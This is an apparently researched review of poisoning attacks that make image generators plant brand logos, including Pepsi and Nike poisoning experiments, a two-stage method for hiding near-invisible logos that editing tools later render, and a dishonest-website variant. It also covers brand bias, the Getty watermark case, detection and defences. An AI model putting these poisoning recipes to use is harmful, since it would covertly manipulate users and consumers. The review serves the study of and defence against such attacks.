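Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker can use photographs that already contain a logo, without editing one in. They downloaded 125 photographs with clear Pepsi branding, had a captioning model describe them, and changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions, which left the captions accurate. They duplicated these pictures to make 500, added them to 100,000 ordinary captioned photographs, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the mixture for ten epochs.

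Before poisoning, the model drew no clear brand logo in 160 pictures of a girl drinking a can of cola. After two epochs of poisoning, it still drew cola without a brand. From the third epoch on, most of its images had something like a Pepsi logo, though it was usually poorly drawn. The share with a logo that a person would recognise at once was 3.4% after epoch 4, 29.0% after epoch 6 and 54.8% after epoch 10, so it may still have been rising when training stopped.

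The Pepsi pictures made up 0.5% of the training set, a tenth of the share that Jang and colleagues needed for a similar rate. One reason may be that the original model had probably been trained on images of Pepsi cans, so it only had to connect a familiar design with the word "cola". Jang and colleagues' models had to learn an invented logo from scratch.

Another reason may be that the number of times a model trains on a branded picture matters more than the share of branded pictures in the dataset. An experiment by Suri and colleagues, which aimed to link "boy" to Nike, helps test this idea. They used an image generator to make 300 pictures from prompts that included a Nike T-shirt, then removed the T-shirt from the captions. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on these pictures and 200 clean ones for 50 epochs. The share of "boy" images with a Nike logo rose from 0.9% to 96.9%, as measured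 by GPT-4o on 20 images per test prompt.

| Word and brand | Branded training pictures | Share of training set | Epochs | Branded pictures × epochs | Images with the brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "backpack", invented logos | 30 | 1% | 20 | 600 | 8.5% |
| "backpack", invented logos | 150 | 5% | 20 | 3,000 | 48.5% |
| "backpack", invented logos | 750 | 25% | 20 | 15,000 | 78.5% |
| "cola", Pepsi | 500 | 0.5% | 4 | 2,000 | 3.4% |
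| "cola", Pepsi | 500 | 0.5% | 6 | 3,000 | 29.0% |
| "cola", Pepsi | 500 | 0.5% | 10 | 5,000 | 54.8% |
| "boy", Nike | 300 | 60% | 50 | 15,000 | 96.9% |

The backpack rows assume the same 3,000 pictures and 20 epochs as the main Midjourney experiment. Across the three experiments, the brand's rate follows the total number of branded pictures shown during training much better than their share. For example, the Pepsi model had a higher rate than the 5% backpack model, although its share of branded pictures was a tenth as large. But the experiments also differed in models, training settings and ways of recognising a brand, so this pattern is only suggestive.

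If the pattern holds, linking a brand to a word is a more plausible way to poison a large web dataset than a trigger-free attack. The Pepsi share was ten times the share of LAION-400M that $1,000 could have bought through expired web domains, while the trigger-free tests used at least 500 times what $1,000 could have bought. An advertiser would still have to compete with other pictures of the same product, and a web crawl contains many cola pictures with Coca-Cola logos. A product whose pictures are rare or mostly unbranded would be an easier target.

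Before trigger-free poisoning, *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) linked "burger" to McDonald's, "coffee" to Starbucks and "drink" to Coca-Cola. In its scenario, a fast-food company pays the maker of an image generator to do this, so the attacker changes the model itself and doesn't need to fool anyone into using a dataset. In the simplest version, which required no training, code added the brand to the prompt or replaced the ordinary word with it before the model processed the text.

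Their strongest result on Stable Diffusion came from retraining the part of the model that interprets prompts, using 250 pictures per brand. A classifier then labelled 88% of the generated images as the brand, about six times the rate for the unmodified model. However, the classifier's only options were the brand, the ordinary product and neither. A captioning program with no fixed options named the brand for only 39% of the images, which is probably a better guide to how often a viewer would notice it.

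More recently, Chen and colleagues needed fewer than 20 generated pictures to prepare the training data for a LoRA that links a broad word to a brand. Their attacks often had success rates of nearly 100%.

### What it costs to go without a trigger

An attacker who wants the logo in nearly half of the relevant images must alter 20 times as many pictures if no word is linked to the logo, 3,000 instead of 150. Ho and colleagues needed 273 seconds per picture for the same insertion method. At that rate, one graphics card would take about 11 hours to alter 150 pictures and more than nine days to alter 3,000.

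Putting the logo in every picture also makes it easier to find. If 5% of a dataset contains the logo, a random sample of 20 pictures has only a 26% chance of including two or more with the logo. If every picture contains it, any sample of two will show it twice.

In return, the trigger-free attacker gets a logo that can appear for any prompt. How much this is worth depends on how often people type the word. Suppose a share $s$ of all prompts contains "4K, high quality", and a model with the linked logo never draws it for the others. At a ratio of 25%, the linked version then produces more logos overall if

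$$0.65\,s > 0.105,\qquad\text{that is, if } s > 0.16 .$$

So if more than about one prompt in six contained the phrase, the attacker would get more logos by linking the logo to it. Few prompts mention a backpack, so linking the logo to that word would produce fewer logos overall. A company that makes backpacks might not mind, because the logo would appear on its own kind of product. Jang and colleagues don't report how often the linked models drew the logo for prompts without the word. If the models sometimes did, the phrase could be somewhat rarer than one prompt in six and still produce more logos.

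A common word is a trigger only in a weak sense, because the attacker wants people to type it, whereas an ordinary trigger is secret. A tester may well type it too. If someone asked the 5% backpack model for four pictures of a backpack, there would be about a 93% chance that at least one contained a logo. The distinction also weakens as the word becomes more common. If the word appeared in every caption, it would no longer set the altered pictures apart, and the attack would effectively be trigger-free.

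Still, linking the logo to a phrase leaves evidence that a trigger-free attack does not. Someone who suspects a phrase can run the same prompts with and without it, and the logo should appear mainly when the phrase is there. Someone with the dataset can sort the pictures by the words in their captions. In the "4K, high quality" dataset, every picture captioned with that phrase would have the same logo, which would be obvious in a sample of ten. It is hard to know which words to try, but a program could go through all the common ones.

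### Logos too faint to see

Tying the logo to a word reduces the number of altered pictures, but the logo in each one is still visible. Sun and colleagues found a way to also hide the logo in the generated image. Their method relies on people often making a picture with one model and then changing it with another, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT Image. A poisoned generator puts a barely perceptible logo in the background, too faint for people to notice, and the editing model later draws it clearly on something the user asks for.

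In one example, a user asks the poisoned generator for a person holding flowers. The picture looks normal, but its plain background contains an almost invisible Chanel logo. The user then asks an editor to replace the flowers with a handbag, and the new bag has a Chanel logo on it. The user didn't mention Chanel and would naturally suspect the editor, though nobody has tampered with it.

Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens because such editors regenerate the whole picture, even for a small change. An editor therefore also processes details that the user can't see, and may treat them as part of what the user wants. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measure only the editors' output, not how they use the faint logo.

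To find out when the effect occurs, the researchers made 100 pictures with a clean generator. They added a Mercedes-Benz logo to the pictures by shifting the colour values of the logo's pixels by 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. They then gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Flash with various requests.

The effect depended on a plain background. The researchers measured the variety of colours in each picture by its entropy, and the effect nearly disappeared above a value of 3, which corresponds to eight equally common colours. In a busier picture, other details interfere with the faint logo. A visible planted logo, by contrast, blends in best when the picture is complex.

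The logo appeared more often when the request fit the brand. When the user asked for a car, the Mercedes-Benz logo appeared on it 45% of the time, compared with 4% for a bag. An ordinary word works here much as it did in the cola experiment, except that the user types it at the editing stage and the attacker doesn't have to train the editor to make the connection. The editor has already learned from its own training data that Mercedes-Benz logos belong on cars.

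### Teaching a generator to hide a logo

In the poisoning attack, the attacker has no control over the generator after the user downloads it, so the generator has to produce both the plain background and the faint logo by itself. Sun and colleagues took 1,000 prompts written by real users, added instructions for a simple layout, generated the pictures, and put a faint logo in each one. They then fine-tuned a version of FLUX with LoRA.

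Ordinary fine-tuning failed because the model kept drawing detailed backgrounds and either ignored the logo or drew it so strongly that anyone could see it. The model would ignore a faint logo because leaving it out barely increases the training error. In terms of pixel values, missing a logo that differs from its surroundings by 2 levels adds only $(2/100)^2$, or one 2,500th, as much squared error as missing one that differs by 100.

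The researchers solved this by training in two stages. In the first, the model learned only the layout, with small objects and a large, plain background. They added a penalty for anything that appeared in the background. In the second stage, they introduced the logo and at first gave it much more weight in the training objective, so that the model learned its shape and position. They then gradually reduced that weight until the model was training on the faint logo itself.

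The faint-logo attack requires training in two stages with special penalties, and someone who only publishes a dataset can't make the user do that. The attacker therefore has to distribute a finished model or add-on, and the user has to choose it even though it strongly tends to produce sparse pictures with empty backgrounds. That tendency could suit product photographs, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted a crowded street.

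The two-stage method succeeded on FLUX, which works on compressed pictures. This is compatible with Meintz and colleagues' result for invisible watermarks in such models, because they tested whether a watermark passes on by its own, whereas Sun and colleagues trained the model specifically to reproduce the mark. A large shape in a slightly different colour probably also survives compression better than a fine pattern of noise.

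### How often the hidden logo comes out

Sun and colleagues tested six designs, each with its own poisoned model. Four were the logos of Apple, Mercedes-Benz, Chanel and McDonald's, and two were their own drawings of a flower and of Mount Fuji. When the poisoned model had put a logo in the picture, Gemini drew it visibly in 44.2% of cases and GPT Image 1.5 in 43.2%. Without an attack, the rate was close to zero.

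Some of the hidden logos were not faint enough. The researchers used a standard model of human vision to estimate whether a person could notice each logo before editing, and it classed 70.6% of Gemini's successes and 76.9% of GPT Image's as imperceptible. The logo was both imperceptible before editing and visible afterward in 31.2% of all cases for Gemini and 33.2% for GPT Image, or 32.2% on average. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether users would miss these logos, for example on a bright screen.

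The researchers describe the 32.2% as a share of all edited images, but the rates behind it cover only pictures in which the poisoned model had managed to place a logo. The rate for all pictures must be lower. They call the share of pictures with a logo substantial for every design and lowest for Chanel. If it were 70%, for instance, the overall rate would be

$$0.70\times 0.322\approx 0.23 .$$

The researchers also used a language model to pick editing requests relevant to each logo from a large collection. Someone who adds a tree to a picture with a hidden Mercedes-Benz star would rarely see the star in the result. The 32.2% therefore applies to edits that request a relevant kind of object, and the average over all edits would be much lower.

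The attack generally worked better for famous brands than for the researchers' own designs, probably because the editing tools had already learned which products those brands make. Mercedes-Benz with Gemini was an exception, at 15%, which the researchers attribute to blurred edges in the hidden logo. Even the two new designs are a poor test of how the attack would work for an unknown company, because the editing requests asked for flowers or a mountain, and the researchers looked for flowers with large petals or a snowy, flat-topped volcano. A new company's abstract symbol has no such natural subject, so an editing tool might not draw it on anything. By contrast, Jang and colleagues' visible logos worked even though they were invented.

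In another version of the attack, a dishonest website generates the pictures itself. It adds a request for a minimalist picture with a solid background to the user's prompt, then shifts the pixels in the shape of the logo before returning the result. The website can use an ordinary, unpoisoned model because it controls every picture. The logo appeared in 52.3% of the images edited by Gemini and 36.5% of those edited by GPT Image, an average of 44.4%. For the same requests without a hidden logo, the average was 2.7%.

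The website also has more control over how strong the mark is. According to the vision model, a shift of 1 or 2 levels was invisible for every design, and a shift of 4 or more was always visible. Stronger and larger logos appeared in the edited images more often, so the attacker has to trade success against secrecy. Both editors date from 2025, and newer ones might have quite different rates.

### Why Silent Branding did badly as a baseline

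To see how much their own two-stage training helped, Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with Jang and colleagues' approach. The model produced only a few logos, all visible and all for Apple or McDonald's.

The task here was to learn a nearly invisible mark, which Jang and colleagues never claimed their method could do, so the result isn't a failed replication of their work. They also avoided plain pictures, which the faint-logo attack requires. Ordinary fine-tuning failed to pick up a difference of 2 colour levels, which isn't surprising, since Sun and colleagues had designed their two stages to overcome that problem.

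The logos that did appear are not much evidence for the original attack either. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model drew them because Apple and McDonald's are common brands that it sometimes draws anyway. The comparison therefore shows that two-stage training matters for faint logos, but not how well the original method works for visible ones. A fair test would be to insert visible logos into complex pictures, fine-tune the same version of FLUX, and compare the result with the rates Jang and colleagues measured for FLUX.

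### Repainting the background

Because the faint logo needs a plain background, Sun and colleagues propose repainting that background before the picture goes to the editor. One model finds the smooth areas, and an inpainting model then regenerates them with a general instruction to clean up the image. The user doesn't need to know whether the picture contains a logo, or which one.

The researchers count the defence as successful if no logo appears, which was the case for 92.3% of the pictures from poisoned models and 87.4% of those from the dishonest website. These figures slightly overstate the defence's effect, because many pictures would have had no logo without it. If the 87.4% refers to pictures edited by Gemini, which the researchers used by default, about 48% would have had no logo anyway. In that case, the defence reduced the logo rate from about 52% to 13%, preventing roughly three-quarters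 of the logos. Some of the remaining logos may not come from the attack. The defence succeeded least often for Apple, and the editors sometimes draw an Apple logo without any hidden mark.

Repainting changes part of the user's picture, though in most cases the picture still matched the prompt about as well as before. A user who only wants to check for a hidden logo could try raising the contrast instead. If the background is truly plain, a twentyfold increase turns a difference of 2 levels into 40, which is easy to see. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, and slight natural variations in the background might obscure the logo.

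Neither remedy helps against a visible logo on a backpack, which isn't in the plain background and can be seen without extra contrast. They also don't address the attack in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Sun, Jie and Liu, 2025), which changes neither the model nor its training data. Some services save time by reusing half-finished images for similar prompts, so an attacker can submit prompts that mention a logo and have it appear in other people's pictures. In a simulation with FLUX, this happened for about 2,100 of a million prompts.

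## Brands and watermarks that unpoisoned generators add unasked

Unpoisoned image generators also draw brands the prompt doesn't mention, a tendency known as brand bias. An unexpected Coca-Cola logo might come from a poisoned dataset or from ordinary photographs in a web crawl, and a user can't tell which from the picture alone. A stray logo is therefore stronger evidence of poisoning if a clean generator would rarely draw it.

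### Thirty everyday products

Chang and colleagues, who ran the cola-to-Pepsi experiment, also audited nine unpoisoned generators. They picked 30 everyday products and wrote a prompt for each, such as "a girl drinking a can of cola" or "a girl holding a laptop". They used each prompt in three forms: as written, with "with brand" added, and with "without brand" added. For each form, the five open models made 160 images apiece and the four closed ones made 20 apiece, for a total of 79,200 images. The researchers judged them all by hand.

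The table gives the share of images with a clearly recognisable logo when the prompt said nothing about brands.

| Generator | Images per prompt | Cola | Laptop | Luxury SUV | Average over 30 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 160 | 9% | 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 160 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| SDXL | 160 | 41% | 6% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 160 | 74% | 12% | 0% | 2.9% |
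| Flux-1 | 160 | 59% | 24% | 35% | 8.3% |
| DALL-E 2 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DALL-E 3 | 20 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Midjourney | 20 | 35% | 85% | 30% | 6.5% |
| TongYiWangXiang | 20 | 70% | 20% | 0% | 6.8% |

The averages include the 17 products missing from the researchers' tables of rates, each counted as zero. Most products never appeared with a clear logo, but a few did very often. One prompt, "a girl holding a luxury bag with monogram", also raises Flux-1's average a lot. It is almost a request for a brand's mark, and one appeared 96% of the time. Without that prompt, Flux-1's average falls to 5.3%.

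The figures for the closed models are rough, and much less precise than those for the open models. Midjourney's 85% for laptops is 17 images out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. DALL-E 3 drew no Apple logos on its 20 laptops, but a model that adds the logo to 10% of laptop images would still produce none in a set of 20 about 12% of the time.

Chang and colleagues report that newer open models draw more logos because their pictures are more realistic. That seems right overall, since a model that draws products poorly will also draw their labels poorly. But the increase isn't steady. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew fewer logos than 1.4, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew none on luxury SUVs, while the older SDXL drew them on 13%.

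For nearly all the products that the generators added logos to, a single brand accounted for more than 73% of the branded images. A company that leads its market tends to have an even bigger lead in the images. This is what one would expect if many laptop photographs on the web show an Apple logo but are captioned just "laptop". A model trained on them would learn to associate the word with the logo, and classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates whatever the prompt makes more likely, could increase the leading brand's lead further.

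A company might also tilt its generator towards its own interests. Chang and colleagues checked for this in TongYiWangXiang, whose parent company was an early investor in the carmaker Xiaopeng, and found that it drew Teslas more often than other brands. This is only weak evidence against favouritism, because at most eight of the 60 electric-car pictures had a clear logo.

Flux-1's average of 8.3% is close to the 10.5% that Jang and colleagues measured for a trigger-free logo at a poisoning ratio of 25%, so counting branded pictures would not distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one. But the clean model's logos belong to several companies and appear mostly on a few products, whereas each poisoned model drew one company's logo on many kinds of things.

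### Asking for no logo

Adding "without brand" to the prompt works badly as a remedy. Among the open models, the logo rate rose in 18 combinations of model and product and fell in 11. Many of these changes involve only a few images, but some are large. The share of laptops with a clear logo rose from 24% to 59% for Flux-1 and from 12% to 59% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding "with brand" had almost the same effect on laptops (67%) as adding "without brand", as if only the word "brand" mattered. Captions rarely list what a picture lacks, so training gives a model few examples of "without". But this can't be the whole explanation, because "with brand" left Flux-1's laptops at 22%, well below the figure for "without brand", and both phrases cut Stable Diffusion 3.5's cola logos, from 74% to 3% and 0%.

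A more elaborate remedy comes from Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CIDER*. Their program generates a picture and checks it for logos and for a brand's typical look, such as a castle in the Disney style. If it finds either, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro breaks the brand's look down into features and suggests alternatives to each. The program then scores every alternative $a$:

$$S(a)=w\,\big(1-\cos(E_a,E_f)\big)+(1-w)\cos(E_a,E_\rho).$$

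$E_a$, $E_f$ and $E_\rho$ are the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for the alternative, the brand's feature and the main subject of the prompt. The first term is large for alternatives unlike the brand, and the second is large for alternatives that suit the subject. The program adds the best alternatives to the prompt and generates the picture again. The researchers chose $w=0.4$. At lower values the program often replaced one brand with another, and at higher values its suggestions were so incoherent that the generator went back to drawing the usual brands.

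To measure the result, they devised a Brand Neutrality Score. Gemini lists the brands it finds in an image, with a confidence $s_i$ for each, starting with the most certain. The score is

$$\text{BNS}=\exp\Big(-0.75\sum_i 0.9^{\,i-1}s_i\Big).$$

The researchers tested four generators on 220 prompts. An image with no brand scores 100%, an image with one brand that Gemini is certain about scores 47%, and an image with two such brands scores 24%.

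| Generator | Plain prompt | "No logo" added | Prompt rewritten by CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 29.7% | 38.8% | 43.9% |
| SDXL | 32.4% | 38.8% | 51.8% |
| FLUX.1 | 31.8% | 33.7% | 46.5% |
| Seedream 3.0 | 29.9% | 38.8% | 48.9% |

Rewriting clearly works better than adding "no logo", but Shen and colleagues overstate this when they conclude that it effectively eliminates the bias. Even after rewriting, Gemini detected some sign of a brand in at least 48% of SDXL's images and 56% of Imagen 4's. These minimums come from the average scores. No image can score below zero, so the share of images with a perfect score can't be higher than the average.

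The low scores for plain prompts don't show how often these generators add brands in ordinary use either. The researchers wrote the prompts to elicit brands, and more than half were meant to elicit several at once, such as basketball sneakers next to a bottle of sports drink. The score counts a familiar style as well as a logo. Gemini both rewrote the prompts and judged the results, which could inflate the method's results, although graduate students who compared the images also preferred the rewritten versions.

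Shen and colleagues left out DALL-E because its filters often removed branded content before they could study it. Such filtering could also explain why Apple logos were missing in Chang and colleagues' audit. But any such filter must have gaps, since DALL-E 3 drew a clear brand on 8 of 20 bags of potato chips.

*From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, a benchmark paper by Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), reports much higher rates. The target brand was present in 49% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 62% from SDXL, 73% from FLUX.1-dev and 75% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. These rates don't represent ordinary prompts, because the researchers kept a prompt only if a trial image showed the brand, and about 50 of the prompts for each brand name it outright. The others hint at it, for example with "German car".

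They also used a language model to judge the images, and it reported a brand in about a fifth of pictures that had none. When the researchers erased the badges from 99 pictures of BMWs, the model still identified every car as a BMW, presumably from details like the grille. The benchmark is therefore no use as a baseline for stray logos. Its results do match Chang and colleagues' findings that newer generators tend to draw brands more readily and that asking for no brand has little effect. In Malarz and colleagues' tests, that request lowered the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

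Other methods change the model itself to erase a brand. One of these cut the rate for FLUX.1-dev from 75% to 18%, but it changed much more than the logo. The new pictures scored only 14% for similarity to the old ones.

Imagen 4 and Seedream 3.0, both from 2025, are the newest generators in these three studies. Rates differ so much between models that one model's rate is a poor predictor of its successor's.

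### A watermark that nobody planted

Getty Images licenses photographs and prints its name across the previews on its websites. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned to draw that watermark and the one used by Getty's stock-image site, iStock. The generator picked up these repeated marks without an attacker's involvement. The details came out when Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the model, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith reviewed them in the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025).

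The two sides' technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion draws the watermark, often distorted, because some of its training pictures had it. They thought the model had probably needed many different watermarked pictures, because training on copies of a single one would have made it memorise the whole picture. This matches Jang and colleagues' experiments, in which the logo was the only thing that many different pictures had in common.

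The judge looked at each version of the model separately because Stability had trained them on different data. She found that versions 1.2 to 1.4, from August 2022, had produced both Getty's and iStock's watermarks for ordinary users. Versions 2.0 and 2.1, from later that year, had produced only Getty's. For SDXL and version 1.6, both from 2023, she found no evidence of either watermark in ordinary use. Getty's side had tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from those two models, using prompts designed to produce one, and failed. Other tests produced one watermark from SDXL and three from version 1.6, but the prompts copied or reworded Getty's captions or, in one case, named Getty.

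The judge found limited trade mark infringement by watermarks from the early versions, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. She refused Stability permission to appeal but allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright question, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the appeal hearing in 2026.

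### How often the watermark appeared

Her findings about ordinary users mean only that at least one person in the UK had probably generated such a picture. She could not set an overall rate from either side's experiments. Stability ran 1,000 real users' prompts through four versions of the model, including 1.4 and 2.1, and got no watermark in 4,000 images from each. If a version put a watermark in one image in a thousand, the chance of seeing none in 4,000 would be about 2%, or somewhat higher because several images shared each prompt. But both experts thought the prompts leaned towards art, and Stability's expert said the test probably underestimated the rate. Both experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overestimated it.

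In October 2022, a user told Getty about a prompt that put the iStock watermark on well over half of the resulting images. Someone had written to Stability the month before to warn that any prompt containing "vector art" very often produced it. Prompts containing "news photo" could also produce the Getty watermark. iStock sells a lot of vector art and Getty a lot of news photographs, so a large share of the training pictures captioned with those words probably had their watermarks.

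Stable Diffusion's watermarks therefore seem closer to the logos that Jang and colleagues linked to the word "backpack" than to their trigger-free logos. But the watermarks weren't tied completely to particular words in the prompt. Users also got them from "photo of two girls hugging" and from a prompt for a Japanese temple garden, where about half of the images had something like Getty's grey stamp.

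Stability's internal messages offer a rough check on the idea that a model draws an uncaptioned mark about as often as it sees one in training. In February 2023, an employee discussing watermarks in a model's output said that half of the data had them. A month later, another wrote that an early version of SDXL was producing a watermark in every other image. The two figures agree closely if both remarks concern the same data, but they are offhand estimates and seem to cover watermarks of all kinds.

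Jang and colleagues' logo did much worse than the watermark at the same share of training images, perhaps because a watermark fits on any picture or because Stability trained its model for far longer.

The logo experiments don't show whether a model can learn to add a mark unasked when much less than a quarter of its training pictures carry it. The Getty case also helps answer that question. Getty alleged that Stability had used millions of its pictures. Stability trained on LAION datasets, which contain billions of pictures, so even ten million would be less than 1%. A model can evidently learn a mark that rare from a web crawl, at least when the marked pictures tend to have certain words in their captions.

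This doesn't make web-scale poisoning cheap, because $1,000 could have bought only enough expired web domains to supply far fewer pictures than Getty alleged. The experts mentioned a study in which models memorised whole pictures that appeared 200 to 3,000 times in the training data, but they couldn't say whether a watermark needs a similar number. A watermark is also easier to learn than a blended logo, because it looks much the same on every picture.

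### What filtering achieved

From version 1.2 on, Stability filtered out training pictures with an estimated watermark probability above 50%. Watermarks kept appearing in generated images through version 2.1, so the filter left many marked pictures behind. Before releasing SDXL, Stability made another effort to remove them, aimed partly at Getty's watermark, and the judge inferred that it had worked well enough to stop the problem in ordinary use. She relied partly on an absence of complaints, which is reasonable evidence here because users had readily complained on Reddit about earlier versions and Getty had searched hard for examples.

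While testing the new model, employees noticed that it kept adding random furniture to pictures. One of them suspected this was a side effect of a tool they called the "watermark killer".

Someone trying to filter out a planted logo would have a harder job than Stability, which knew what it was looking for. Watermarks also have a recognisable style, even when the company is unfamiliar. Stability's users recognised Getty's name in the picture and worked out where it had come from, which they could hardly have done with an unknown company's logo.

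### Telling bias from poisoning

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a stray logo as evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{logo})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{logo})}=\frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{logo}\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{logo}\mid\text{clean})}.$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose SDXL draws a can of cola with a clear logo, almost certainly Coca-Cola's. The clean model did this 41% of the time. Even if a poisoned model did it every time, the fraction would be only about 2.5, so the picture is very weak evidence of poisoning.

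Suppose a fine-tuned model draws an unknown company's logo on a backpack. A poisoned model might do this 10.5% of the time. If a clean model drew a matching shape once in 1,000 images (a guess, and probably a high one), the fraction would be 105. That is much stronger evidence, but if one shared dataset in 10,000 were poisoned, a single logo would still leave the odds at about 95 to 1 against poisoning.

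Repeated appearances of a logo are stronger evidence of poisoning than a single one, but they aren't proof, because an unpoisoned generator can repeat a logo for reasons other than chance, as the Getty case shows. Its dataset could also include many product photographs from one small shop, all with the shop's logo. If chance were the only innocent explanation, a second appearance in an unrelated picture would multiply the odds of poisoning by 105 again and make it slightly more likely than not, and a third would make it nearly certain.

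How a mark sits in the picture, like the range of things it appears on, can help distinguish these cases from poisoning. A watermark usually lies flat across the image regardless of the objects underneath, while the logos in Jang and colleagues' work follow the surface of a mug or a sleeve.

Clean generators mostly draw the market leader, so a model that kept putting Pepsi on cans of cola would be more suspicious than one that favoured Coca-Cola. Poisoning that promotes the leader would be hardest to spot, because it only raises a rate that is already high. A user would need about 100 images each from the suspect model and the original to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 41% to 60% at the 5% significance level. With samples of 20, the size Chang and colleagues used, the user would usually miss it.

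Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tried to measure this kind of shift without deciding in advance which brand to look for. They compared four generators with versions that they had deliberately biased towards McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. A captioning program described each image, and the researchers counted how often each object word occurred. They then put the counts in order, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and calculated the area under the resulting curve:

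$$B_D=\sum_{i}\frac{\tilde n_i+\tilde n_{i+1}}{2},$$

where $\tilde n_i$ is the rescaled count for word $i$. If many objects are about equally common, the area is large. If a few dominate, it is small. The area shrank as the researchers made the bias stronger.

This could reveal that a fine-tuned model has changed in some way, if the user can compare it with the original. It works poorly for a new company's logo, because a captioning program has no name for the logo and would at best mention "a logo". Much legitimate fine-tuning also narrows what a model draws. For example, a model trained on tarot cards will produce many swords and cups, and that alone will shrink the area.

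These comparisons are hard to make with a closed service, because the user can't see the training data or run an earlier version of the model. A provider could also be adding brands on purpose by rewriting prompts, as Zhu and colleagues proposed for video. If the same car kept appearing in the background, the pictures would look much the same whether the cause was ordinary web photographs in the training data, a poisoned dataset or an advertising contract.

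## Whether brands seen in passing change what people choose

A stray logo benefits an advertiser only if it affects the people who see it. Jang and colleagues assume it does, writing that seeing the logo in generated images "fosters preference for the target brand". They attribute this to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. They tested how the models behave and whether inspectors notice the logo, but not whether anyone likes the logo more afterwards. For that they rely on psychological research, most of which used quite different material.

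### The mere-exposure effect

One experiment they cite is from Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* (1980). The researchers drew 20 irregular black octagons and showed each of 24 people ten of them, five times each. Each showing lasted a thousandth of a second, in dim light, because people in earlier trials couldn't recognise the shapes afterwards under these conditions. The participants then saw ten pairs of octagons, each with one old shape and one new one, for a second per pair. They said which shape they liked better and which they had seen before.

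Participants identified the old shape 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time. If everyone had been guessing, about nine of the 24 people would have picked the old shape in more than half of their pairs. Sixteen did so when choosing the shape they liked, and five did so when choosing the one they thought they had seen. When people said they were only guessing about what they liked, the preference disappeared, and they chose the old shape 48% of the time.

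This is good evidence of an effect, but people were choosing between two meaningless shapes and had no other reason to prefer one. Even then, exposure moved the result only ten percentage points from the 50% expected by chance. Someone choosing between two backpacks can also consider price, size and past experience.

Psychologists disagree about whether exposure to something increases liking for it when people are unaware of seeing it. De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, hid pictures with continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye keep a person from seeing a picture shown to the other. This let them show the pictures for longer than a thousandth of a second, and they checked on every trial whether the person had seen anything. Exposure increased liking only when people were aware of the pictures.

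This dispute matters less for a logo on a backpack, which is easy to see, than for the nearly invisible logos that Sun and colleagues hid in plain backgrounds. If de Zilva and colleagues are right, those hidden logos probably don't help the brand until an editing tool draws them clearly.

A bigger problem for visible logos is that viewers may not pay attention to them. *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, a paper about advertising images, describes an experiment in which people repeatedly saw a red polygon and a green one combined in a single figure. They came to like only the polygon they had paid attention to, although both were easy to see. A viewer who looks at the hill and the sky and ignores the backpack may therefore not come to like the logo. Some research even suggests that people like an object less after ignoring it while looking for something else.

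Liking doesn't keep growing with exposure, either. A meta-analysis that combined 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking rises at first and then falls, roughly as

$$\text{liking}(n)=a+bn-cn^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of exposures and $b$ and $c$ are positive. Liking peaks at $n=b/2c$. The pattern held for visual material but not for sounds, and it held for exposures shorter than ten seconds, which is probably as long as most people look at a picture online. But $b$ and $c$ depend on the material and the procedure, so the general pattern doesn't tell an advertiser how many logos are too many.

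The effect doesn't always appear. The British Psychological Society describes a study of faces that didn't find it. The researchers suggest that people may not want to say they like or dislike someone based on a face alone, but that explanation wouldn't apply to a logo.

### A branded bottle in everyday photographs

*The power of strangers* (Ferraro, Bettman and Chartrand, 2009) is the closest parallel to a planted logo. It examines what happens when people repeatedly see strangers with a particular brand during the day. According to the trade publication MarketingProfs, participants looked at photographs while paying attention to people's faces, and some of the photographs showed a person with a branded bottle of water. Afterwards, the researchers thanked participants with a free bottle of water, which they could choose from four popular brands.

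In four studies, Ferraro and colleagues found that repeatedly seeing a brand in photographs of strangers made people more likely to choose it, but only if they weren't aware of having seen it. They attribute the effect to perceptual fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. A familiar bottle is slightly easier to take in than the others, and people can mistake that ease for liking. The effect also depended on how viewers automatically responded to the type of person holding the bottle.

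This resembles the backpack scenario in most important ways. The brand is on an ordinary object in an ordinary scene, the viewer is thinking about something else, and the choice is between real products. But the brands were popular, and participants could take the bottle home a few minutes after seeing it.

The condition about awareness makes repetition risky for an attacker, because each extra logo gives viewers another chance to notice the brand. Suppose each viewer has a 5% chance of noticing the brand each time it appears. After $n$ appearances, $0.95^n$ of viewers still haven't noticed it, which is 60% after ten appearances and 13% after 40. This could explain why, as MarketingProfs reports, the effect failed when people saw too many photographs with the bottle.

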